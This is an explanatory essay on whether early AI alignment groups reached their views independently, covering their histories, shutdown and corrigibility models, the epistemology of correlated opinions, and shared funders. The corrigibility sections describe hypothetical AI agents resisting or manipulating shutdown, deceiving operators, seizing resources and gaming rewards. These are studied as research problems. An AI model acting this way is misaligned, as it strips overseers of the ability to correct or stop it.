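# Were the early schools of AI alignment independent of one another? Their shared funders, forums and people

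## Which early alignment lineages are in question, and how did they differ?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. The field took shape between about 2000 and 2021, and much of its early work concerned machines at least as capable as people, which did not yet exist. Four groups set its direction: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California; the researcher Paul Christiano and those who took up his approach; Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley; and the safety teams at the companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is a lineage in the sense that it had its own founders, diagnosis of the problem and successors.

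The lineages criticised one another's methods, sometimes bluntly, gave very different probabilities of disaster, and disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Yet all four held that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People arguing that the danger is serious sometimes count this agreement as several separate confirmations, but the four lineages may not have reached the view independently.

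The groups defined "alignment" slightly differently. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, written for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even when it misjudges what that is. A well-meaning but mistaken AI could therefore meet his definition but not MIRI's. CHAI's researchers usually spoke of "value alignment", which Filan (2021), introducing an interview with CHAI's Dylan Hadfield-Menell, described as designing algorithms that learn about and pursue the intended goals of users, designers and society.

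### The four lineages

MIRI's lineage is the oldest. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and by MIRI's own account its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he abandoned that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such an AI safe. It took its present name in 2013, when it said it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics (MIRI 2013). This led to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning agent would behave, done before such an agent exists. Soares and Fallenstein argued that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have reason to take resources that people are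 using, deceive its operators and resist correction. They proposed to start with theory, and used chess to explain why. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could run it, but without the idea of a search tree it is hard to say why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence, because they did not think that even extensive testing alone could justify confidence in a machine able to find plans its programmers had never imagined.

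Christiano doubted that the theory had to come first. In November 2016 he argued that developers might build human-level AI with methods much like existing machine learning and without any new insight into how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI, and prosaic alignment is the attempt to align it. If prosaic AI is possible, he saw little reason to delay work on aligning it, since its builders would learn almost nothing along the way that made alignment easier. He worried about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, because it optimises whatever signal is easy to calculate and nobody knew how to make it optimise what people actually want. His example was an automated company trained to maximise profit, which its owners and the courts could restrain only until it outmatched them. One of his proposed remedies was learning from human feedback, in which people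 compare samples of an AI's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions become the reward. Another was amplification, in which a person works with several copies of an AI on questions too hard for either alone, developers train a stronger AI on the answers, and the cycle repeats. According to a later interview (Filan, 2021), Christiano received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language-model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. He also set a lower bar for success than MIRI did. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built them.

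CHAI came from the academic mainstream. Its leader, Stuart Russell, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used textbooks in the subject. The center announced its launch in August 2016. CHAI argued that the field had defined its task wrongly. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective to maximise, but people cannot write down their objectives correctly, so a more capable machine pursues the wrong thing more effectively. CHAI proposed leaving the machine uncertain about what people want and letting it learn from what they do. The formal version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those are. A description by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy lists other topics the center might study, including human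 inconsistency and the meaning of loosely defined terms such as "health".

The industry safety teams are less clearly a lineage, because they worked inside three companies and had no single founder. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, and Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Safety researchers at all three tended to start from existing learning algorithms and ask how those go wrong. Reward functions are hard to design, and learning systems find shortcuts. One program, for example, learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it could not lose. The natural remedy is to change the training method and then prove or test that the change works. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google and OpenAI wrote with academic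 colleagues in 2016, set out a research programme along these lines. MIRI compared that paper with its own two research agendas and found different approaches to the same problem, with a fair amount of overlap.

### How each would handle a machine that resists shutdown

The differences are easiest to see on the problem of machines resisting shutdown, which all four lineages took up within about two and a half years. A machine that maximises some objective will usually achieve more of it by staying on, so it can have a reason to disable its off switch even without a survival instinct. For example, a machine whose task is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it has been shut down.

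In *Corrigibility*, MIRI's treatment of the subject, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate its programmers, tends to repair its own safety measures, and preserves these properties in any successor it builds. They reduce the problem to three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's reward comes from its normal objective if the programmers leave the button alone, and from a separate objective for shutting down if they press it.

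The agent's incentive then depends on the size of that payoff. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it carries on and 4 if it shuts down, and the chance of a press is one half. Its expected score is 7. If it can give up one point to make the press impossible, it gets 9, so it has reason to interfere with the button. If the shutdown payoff is 20 instead, the agent gains by getting the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its programmers into pressing it. It has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed only when the two payoffs are equal. Soares and colleagues did not regard this indifference as a solution. They knew of no objective that met all their conditions, and they called the problem "wide-open".

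They also rejected in advance a fix that sounds much like CHAI's. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but left unsure what produces it, will be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

CHAI's researchers thought that uncertainty could do more than this. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a robot three options: act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide. Call the plan's value to the human U, which the human knows and the robot does not. A rational human allows the plan when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. The robot's incentive to leave the decision to her is therefore

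Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Δ is never below zero. Say the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 6, because the human blocks the bad case. So the robot has a positive reason to keep its off switch working, which is more than the indifference that MIRI's model could offer.

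Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants and on the human choosing reasonably well. If the robot becomes certain, its incentive to let itself be switched off (Δ) falls to zero. If the human chooses badly, Δ can become negative, and they concede that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

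A third, more serious weakness appears when programmers make a mistake in the code that tells the robot how preferences translate into rewards, a case Carey (2017) examined in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In his example, there is a 10 per cent chance that a plus sign has replaced a minus. In half of those cases, the robot sees an action as worth 54 when its true value is −50, and it goes ahead whatever the human recommends. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot does not believe it can learn anything from the human about the action's value. Those cases lower the average score by 2.5 points in a game where nobody can win more than 2. Carey restored a positive result, 0.9, by hard-coding obedience to the switch, but a robot that can avoid the situation in which the switch works will sometimes do so. His objection seems to me decisive against treating the off-switch theorem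 as a safety guarantee, since people want an off switch mostly for when something else has already failed.

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) considered both treatments more delicate than necessary. His proposed AI acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it stop when told to. It therefore turns off without any balancing of payoffs or new evidence. It doesn't need a deep model of human values to predict that a person who presses "off" wants it off. He added that a roughly corrigible AI will help its overseer correct the remaining errors, so developers don't have to make it perfectly corrigible from the start. He also made an argument against CHAI similar to Carey's, that the machine and its overseer become adversaries if the machine's way of inferring values departs slightly from what the overseer would conclude on reflection.

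According to Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that an AI might look corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano did not accept the picture of machine reasoning behind this, but he granted that corrigibility acquired through training can fail in unfamiliar conditions and is not adequate protection against such failures by itself.

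DeepMind's contribution, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (June 2016), addressed a narrower question. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford assumed that the designers had already chosen the right reward and studied how interruptions affect learning. In their example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot learns that going out brings little reward, so it stays in.

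They proposed treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, outside the task it is learning. Some standard algorithms, such as Q-learning, then need no change. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available next, whatever the robot was forced to do, so interruptions leave no bias in the long run. Sarsa, a related algorithm, needs a small change because it learns from the action that actually followed. Neither MIRI nor CHAI could offer such proofs about algorithms that engineers already used. However, the proofs hold only in the limit of long learning and don't address the problem of wrong objectives, which worried everyone else.

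### Other organisations and movements

Five other names recur in the history of these lineages. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest early philanthropic funder of alignment research. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an Oxford research centre, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that studied large risks to humanity's future until it closed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. The rationalist community is the group of readers and writers that grew around Yudkowsky's essays and the website LessWrong.

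### Foundings in order

- **27 July 2000:** the Singularity Institute, later MIRI (the exact day comes from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*)
- **2005:** FHI
- **2010:** DeepMind
- **2013:** the Singularity Institute becomes MIRI and turns to mathematical research; its agent-foundations agenda follows in December 2014
- **2014:** FLI
- **December 2015:** OpenAI
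- **August 2016:** CHAI
- **November 2016:** Christiano's case for prosaic alignment
- **2021:** Anthropic and Christiano's Alignment Research Center

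## When does agreement between several groups count as independent evidence?

Suppose four doctors tell a family that a patient has tuberculosis. Four opinions sound much better than one, but their worth depends on how the doctors came to agree:

- Three of them copied the first doctor's note. This is influence.
- All four read the same X-ray. This is a common source, meaning an earlier person, text or event from which apparently separate opinions derive.
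- The family telephoned doctors until it had found four who said tuberculosis. This is selection.
- The first doctor explained her reasoning, and the others checked it and found it sound.

The doctors' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if they copied a colleague, relied on the same X-ray or were telephoned selectively. Checking a colleague's reasoning resembles copying, since three doctors got the idea from someone else, but their agreement is stronger evidence than copying because each was prepared to disagree. Any of these four explanations could apply to the alignment lineages' agreement that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and more than one may be true.

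### Independence given the truth

Competent people often agree simply because each is usually right. If two people each answer five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly, they must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Agreement alone is therefore no sign that one opinion depends on another. *Belief Dependence*, by the philosopher Zach Barnett (2019), defines independence conditionally. Two opinions about a claim are independent if, supposing the claim is true, learning one gives no further information about the other, and the same holds supposing the claim is false.

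Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, put the point as a ratio. A listener who already knows that X endorses a claim, and then learns that Y does too, should multiply the odds of the claim by

P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim true) ÷ P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim false).

If Y is independent of X, the ratio is the same as for Y alone, and Y's opinion has its full weight. If Y would be as likely to join X in an error as in a truth, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Most real cases lie between these two.

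The X-ray is one of these. Suppose the family starts at even odds, the X-ray points to the wrong diagnosis one time in ten, and each doctor misreads it one time in twenty. One doctor's verdict is then right 86 per cent of the time. If a second doctor reads the same X-ray and agrees, the probability rises to just under 90 per cent. If the second doctor used a separate X-ray, it would rise to 97 per cent. More readers of the same X-ray can't raise it past 90 per cent, because they can correct one another's misreadings but not an error in the X-ray itself.

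People can also share a method without sharing any evidence or ever meeting. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge the sex of chickens from how they strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say that a chicken is male, the probability that it is male is 90 per cent, the same as if only one person had said so, even if they each discovered the method separately. Similarly, two research groups with no money, staff or meetings in common could still count as one source if they reason in the same way from the same assumptions.

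### Counting correlated opinions

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of sources, written n*. For n equally reliable sources, with the same correlation ρ between the errors of every pair,

n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

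The formula comes from averaging measurements. Suppose each opinion is a measurement with a normally distributed error of variance σ². Averaging n independent measurements reduces the variance to σ²/n, because the errors tend to cancel. Errors cancel less when each pair has correlation ρ, so the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and n* is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance. With no correlation n* is n, and with perfect correlation it is 1. As n grows, n* approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand sources count as fewer than 1.67 independent ones.

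Suppose someone's prior, the probability she gives the claim before hearing any endorsement, is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that each endorsement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. Four independent endorsements triple the odds four times, to 81 to 19, or 81 per cent. If the endorsements are correlated, she multiplies the original odds by 3 raised to the power n*.

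| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Effective number of sources, from four | Ceiling, however many sources | Belief after four endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | none | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 15% |

Most of the loss comes at low correlations. With a correlation of only 0.2, the listener goes from thinking the claim is probably true to thinking it is slightly more likely false than true.

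The values of ρ are illustrative, because four opinions about an event that has not happened are far too few to estimate how their errors correlate. The scaling is exact only for equally correlated normal signals that all give the same reading. It is approximate here because "this group takes the risk seriously" is a yes-or-no verdict, and because some pairs of groups will be closer than others. The table therefore shows roughly how quickly dependence weakens agreement as evidence, and its percentages are not estimates of the danger from AI.

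### Does a second believer who checks the argument add evidence?

Goldman's example of influence is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would endorse his claim whether it was true or false, so Goldman's ratio is 1 and even a thousand followers add no evidence, although each is as reliable as the guru and would get the same weight in a simple count. A follower who agrees with the guru only 80 or 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing if he is equally likely to agree when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

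A person can get an idea from someone else without being a reflector. Goldman describes two ways a second believer can add evidence. She may reach the claim without the first believer's help, for instance through her own experiment. Or she may listen to his reasons, think of objections he never considered, and find that the objections fail. In either case, if he had wrongly accepted the claim, she might have rejected it.

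Jennifer Lackey went further in a 2013 essay, which Barnett discusses at length. She distinguished people who merely parrot a source from people who rely on it autonomously. Autonomous believers assess the source's reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already believe. She argued that their opinions can depend on one another and still count as more than one. She rejected the general principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, at least among peers, meaning people with equal evidence and reasoning ability. She agreed that parrots add nothing, but her reason was that they reason badly and so are not peers.

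Barnett answers her with the example of a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer to a yes-or-no question, and Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad copies blindly, the answer they share has an 83 per cent chance of being right, the same as Beth's alone. If he checks her answer, corrects half of her mistakes and never spoils a right answer, the chance rises to 91 per cent when they agree. If he had worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, it would be 96 per cent. Chad's agreement after checking is therefore some evidence that the answer is right, even though he started from hers, but it is weaker evidence than if he had worked alone.

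The case is harder for Barnett if Chad doesn't check the answer but does check that Beth is good at logic before he copies it. His trust in her is some evidence that her answer is right, as Lackey said. But once the listener knows that Chad vetted Beth and approved of her, she learns nothing more from his copying. His good opinion of Beth would be equally strong evidence if he had fallen ill and missed the exam. Barnett concludes that agreement adds nothing when someone who knew the circumstances could have predicted it with certainty. The chicken example also counts against Lackey's explanation, because the people judging chickens reason well and are one another's peers, yet it still doesn't matter how many of them agree.

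The three philosophers are closer than their stated principles suggest. All of them give weight to a listener who assesses a claim critically, but not to one who merely repeats it. Barnett better explains the cases in between, because he separates the checking, which is evidence, from the agreement that follows from it. However, David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

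If a researcher learned about AI risk from someone else, her agreement is still evidence for the argument if she would probably have noticed a flaw in it. Who told her first then makes little difference. But if she would have accepted the argument even if it were bad, she was deferring, which means adopting a conclusion without checking the reasoning herself. A sound argument can persuade everyone who examines it without making their agreement weaker evidence.

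Checking an argument protects only against errors the checker can find. If a dozen mathematicians agree that a conclusion follows from its premises, a mistake in the logic is unlikely. But if one premise is a guess about how people will build machines decades from now, none of them can test it, and their agreement makes the guess little more likely to be true.

### Information cascades

People can also defer for good reasons and still leave the group worse off. In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this as an information cascade, and Banerjee published a similar model in the same year. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains it with a bag that contains either mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Each hears the earlier announcements but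 never sees the earlier draws, and each wins a reward for being right. Suppose it goes like this:

1. The first person draws two red marbles and one blue, and says "red".
2. The second draws one red and two blue. She knows that the first person drew at least two reds, so their six marbles together are either evenly split or four to two in favour of red. She says "red".
3. The third also draws one red and two blue. He has heard "red" twice. The second announcement tells him little, since almost any draw would have led to it, but the first still outweighs his own marbles. He says "red".
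4. The fourth draws one red and two blue and says "red" for the same reasons.

Between them, the four people have drawn seven blue marbles and five red ones, and all four have said "red". Three would have said "blue" if they had gone first. Nobody has made a mistake or agreed out of timidity. An outsider who treats the announcements as four separate pieces of evidence will be confident of the wrong colour.

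The result depends on a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be. If there is some chance that a person draws a sample strong enough to outweigh everything she has heard, the group will eventually reach the right answer. Zollman reports that in laboratory versions, groups waste information largely as the model predicts. Some individuals depart from the model by ignoring earlier announcements and going by their own draw, which gives the people after them new information. Others give too much weight to late announcements, which only repeat what the speakers had heard.

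Cascades also happen only when people can see each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. If each person had said which marble she drew, the fourth person could have counted the blue ones. Researchers usually publish their reasons, so the cascade model fits a debate between them poorly. It fits better where outsiders see only a decision, such as a grant, a new hire or a prominent scientist's signature on an open letter. Surveys are a better guide than the model to how often people in alignment deferred to one another.

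### Would less communication have been better?

If contact makes opinions less independent, perhaps researchers should talk to one another less. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found circumstances in which they should. In his simulations, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they don't know whether the new drug's rate is 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. In each round, every doctor gives the drug she prefers to 1,000 patients, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

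Only doctors who use the new drug learn anything about it. If the new drug is better but they all go back to the old one, the research stops and the error becomes permanent. When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch of results can lead the whole group to abandon the new drug at once. When the doctors form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results, someone usually keeps testing it. Doctors in a ring therefore reach the right answer more often, but they take longer.

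*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reruns the model with other numbers and finds that the benefit of limited communication is confined to hard problems. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51 per cent of the time, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was below two percentage points, and at 52.5 per cent it disappeared. The advantage was also small in a larger community. With a hundred doctors and the original 50.1 per cent, the ring reached the right answer in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limited communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and theories that are hard to tell apart. Even then, they think other remedies are better,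 such as researchers who stubbornly keep testing an unpopular option, or a rule that nobody settles a question before enough data have been collected.

In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, however, the fully connected group does better than the ring if researchers often try options they do not currently favour. Zollman's more recent view is that a variety of approaches helps with hard problems and that sparse communication is one of several ways to preserve it. But sparse communication delays agreement, and some of the ways of preserving variety also tend to split a community into hostile camps.

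Early alignment research had few people and very little data, so it was the kind of hard problem where some separation between groups could have helped. But the doctors in Zollman's model exchange test results and get more of them every round. Researchers who discussed whether future machines would be dangerous mostly exchanged arguments, and no trial was going to correct them soon. Zollman's result is a reason to want several lines of research to continue for a while, but it doesn't show how much weight their agreement deserves.

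Although communication can reduce independence, it usually makes individuals more accurate, according to *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024), an analysis of experiments in which people made estimates before and after exchanging information. A family that wants the best single diagnosis should therefore let its doctors confer, but ask for their opinions beforehand if it wants to count them as independent evidence.

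### Agreement that selection guarantees

A different problem arises when a family keeps calling doctors until four of them diagnose tuberculosis. Even if the four examined the patient separately and never spoke to one another, the family can't judge how much their agreement is worth without knowing how many doctors it called.

Suppose that a hundred people independently examine an argument for some claim. Each has a 4 per cent chance of being persuaded if the claim is false and a 12 per cent chance if it is true, so each endorsement is three times as likely if the claim is true, as in the table above. Four people are persuaded, and each founds an institute to work on the problem. Someone who looks only at the institutes sees four endorsements out of four and multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 81. Someone who also counts the 96 people who were not persuaded divides the odds by about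 50, because the argument would probably have persuaded about twelve people if the claim were true.

The example overstates the case against a real field, because most people who do not work on a problem have not examined the argument and rejected it. Many have never encountered it, and some accept it but prefer to do something else, so their absence is much weaker evidence than an informed refusal. Selection can still produce unanimity among people who are otherwise independent and have not copied one another. Hiring and funding can do the same inside an organisation if only those who already worry about a danger apply for the jobs or receive the grants.

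In the extreme case, the groups agree by definition. If a group counts as an alignment lineage only when it takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously, then every lineage will take it seriously, whether or not the risk is real. Both probabilities in Goldman's ratio are then 1, so agreement from a fifth or a tenth lineage would add no evidence that the risk is real. Any evidence would have to come from how many capable people examined the case for the risk and how many of them it convinced.

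## Who paid for each lineage?

The four alignment lineages had overlapping donors. Open Philanthropy made large grants to MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI. Peter Thiel (a co-founder of PayPal), Jaan Tallinn (who helped develop Skype) and Elon Musk (who runs Tesla and SpaceX) each gave to or invested in at least two of the lineages. If these donors kept all four going, the lineages' agreement may partly result from the donors' choices of whom to fund. But some lineages needed this money much more than others. CHAI might not have opened without it, while DeepMind stopped needing any of it in 2014.

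| Funder | MIRI | CHAI | Christiano | Companies with safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $500,000 (2016); $3,750,000 over three years (2017); $2,652,500 over two years (2019); $7,703,750 (2020) | $5,555,550 over five years (2016); $200,000 over two years (2019); $11,955,246 over five years (2021) | — | $30 million over three years to OpenAI (2017) |
| FLI grant competition (money from Musk and Open Philanthropy) | about $250,000 (2015) | about $340,000 to Russell (2015) | about $50,000 (2015) | — |
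| Elon Musk, directly | — | — | — | early investor in DeepMind; less than $45 million in gifts to OpenAI |
| Peter Thiel | $1,627,000 through his foundation (all years) | — | — | early investor in DeepMind |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 (all years) | — | — | early investor in DeepMind; led Anthropic's $124 million round (2021) |
| Cryptocurrency donors and investors | about $2.5 million (2017); about $20 million (2021) | — | — | led Anthropic's $580 million round (2022) |

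The dashes leave out small gifts and money that passed through intermediaries. For instance, Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given MIRI another $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors* list (last updated in April 2026).

Open Philanthropy and MIRI report nearly the same total for Open Philanthropy's gifts to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists grants that add up to $14,756,250, including $150,000 for a retraining programme that the table omits. An earlier edition of MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives $14,758,050.

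### MIRI's early donors

For MIRI's first decade, its lineage was the only one of the four with an organisation to fund, and that organisation was small. It spent about $645,000 in 2010 and $956,000 in 2011, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Thiel's foundation gave slightly more than those two years' spending combined. Thiel also helped to pay for the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran from 2006. In 2013 a third of MIRI's contributions came from a single gift of the cryptocurrency Ripple by its developer, Jed McCaleb.

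MIRI's belief that AI was dangerous predated Thiel's funding, since Yudkowsky had turned to the subject around 2003. Thiel's money helped the institute survive long enough for others to hear its argument.

### The 2015 grant competition

Musk was the first donor whose money reached several lineages at once. In January 2015, FLI published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", around the time of its conference in Puerto Rico. DeepMind's founders signed it, as did research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk then promised FLI $10 million, explaining, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (quoted in Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

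Musk treated a list of signatures as evidence, and his gift could in turn have helped start an information cascade. But the signatures were weak evidence of catastrophic risk, because a researcher who only wanted AI systems to be reliable could have signed the same letter.

FLI set aside up to $6 million of the gift for a first round of grants. According to *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015), about 300 teams applied, requesting about $100 million in total, and reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. A panel made the final choices in late June, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July.

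Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. In about May it told FLI that it planned to contribute at least $1 million, and it settled on $1,186,000, about a sixth of the resulting $7.2 million total. Open Philanthropy writes that the extra money also let FLI spend all of Musk's gift. The gift had to go out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so without other funds FLI could not have spent all of it if any of the winning projects lasted only one or two years.

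The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) rounds the total for its AI safety grants to $7 million, while its online archive, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, now gives $6.5 million.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel while he was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 of them did. Of those 10, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the 10 would have reached the second round without him.

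If that is right, one reviewer made the difference for four of the 37 projects. His support got them considered further but didn't guarantee funding, since most of the proposals he supported were later rejected. Open Philanthropy did not name the four, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them belonged to an alignment lineage. Open Philanthropy's money probably affected more projects than his advocacy did. About eight of the winners were below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by shrinking other grants.

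Three of the four lineages won awards:

- **MIRI:** Benja Fallenstein's project included better toy models of agents that do not resist correction, continuing the work on shutdown that she and her colleagues had begun.
- **CHAI's future leader:** Russell's project at Berkeley was one of several on how machines could learn what people value.
- **Christiano:** he proposed to study a system that does what a human operator would have done if she had been involved, so that she need not approve every decision.

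Their three awards came to roughly $640,000, about 9 per cent of the total. The largest award was more than twice that and paid for a joint centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) puts the award at $1.5 million. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the sum as £1 million and names the recipients as FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

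The competition gave three of the four lineages a common donor, but many of the other winners were university researchers with no connection to any of the four. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received money to make AI systems explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied how a learning system can detect unfamiliar situations.

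FLI's grant competition drew in fewer outsiders than the number of winners suggests. Open Philanthropy judged that eight of the grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. Because reviewers preferred small budgets, FLI advised finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected the small sums were part of the reason. It thought this might also explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI.

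Open Philanthropy also became more worried about proposals that used the label "safety" for research the applicants would have done anyway. A grant for "AI safety" can change how a researcher describes her work without changing what she believes about the future. Counting such projects as further support for the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk would exaggerate how many people had examined that argument and accepted it.

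### Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI and MIRI

CHAI owed its launch to a single donor, Open Philanthropy. Russell estimated in 2016 that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had about $340,000 from the FLI competition, about $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity). But he had committed most of this money or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce the center without substantial new funds. It knew of no other donor likely to provide them soon. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the outcome of an application it considered very competitive.

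The $5,555,550 grant came to $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The January 2021 renewal, recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*, more than doubled the annual rate to $2.4 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away.

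Open Philanthropy was much less enthusiastic about MIRI. It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research agenda, and kept the sum small partly to avoid signalling a stronger endorsement than it intended. In October 2017 it raised its support to $1.25 million a year, largely because a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of one piece of MIRI's mathematics. It now aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget, although its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical that the research was valuable. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 for research, workshops, internships and a summer programme.

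Open Philanthropy's reasons for these grants suggest that it may well have selected people who already shared its concern about advanced AI. It regarded Russell as more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It also counted MIRI's "value alignment" with Open Philanthropy as one point in the institute's favour. A donor that looks for people who take the danger seriously, and tolerates research methods it doubts, will end up with grantees who agree about the danger but disagree about methods.

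The four lineages fit that description, but groups that had recognised a real danger and did not yet know how to prevent it would fit it too. The grants alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Donors and investors behind the companies

DeepMind's early investors included Thiel's Founders Fund, Tallinn, Musk and Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk also recur in the history of the other lineages. The investors' importance to DeepMind ended in January 2014, when Google bought the company. Google then covered DeepMind's losses, which reached hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and was paying for its research by the time Orseau published his work on interruptible agents in 2016. But his co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI, which had shared the largest award in the FLI competition the year before.

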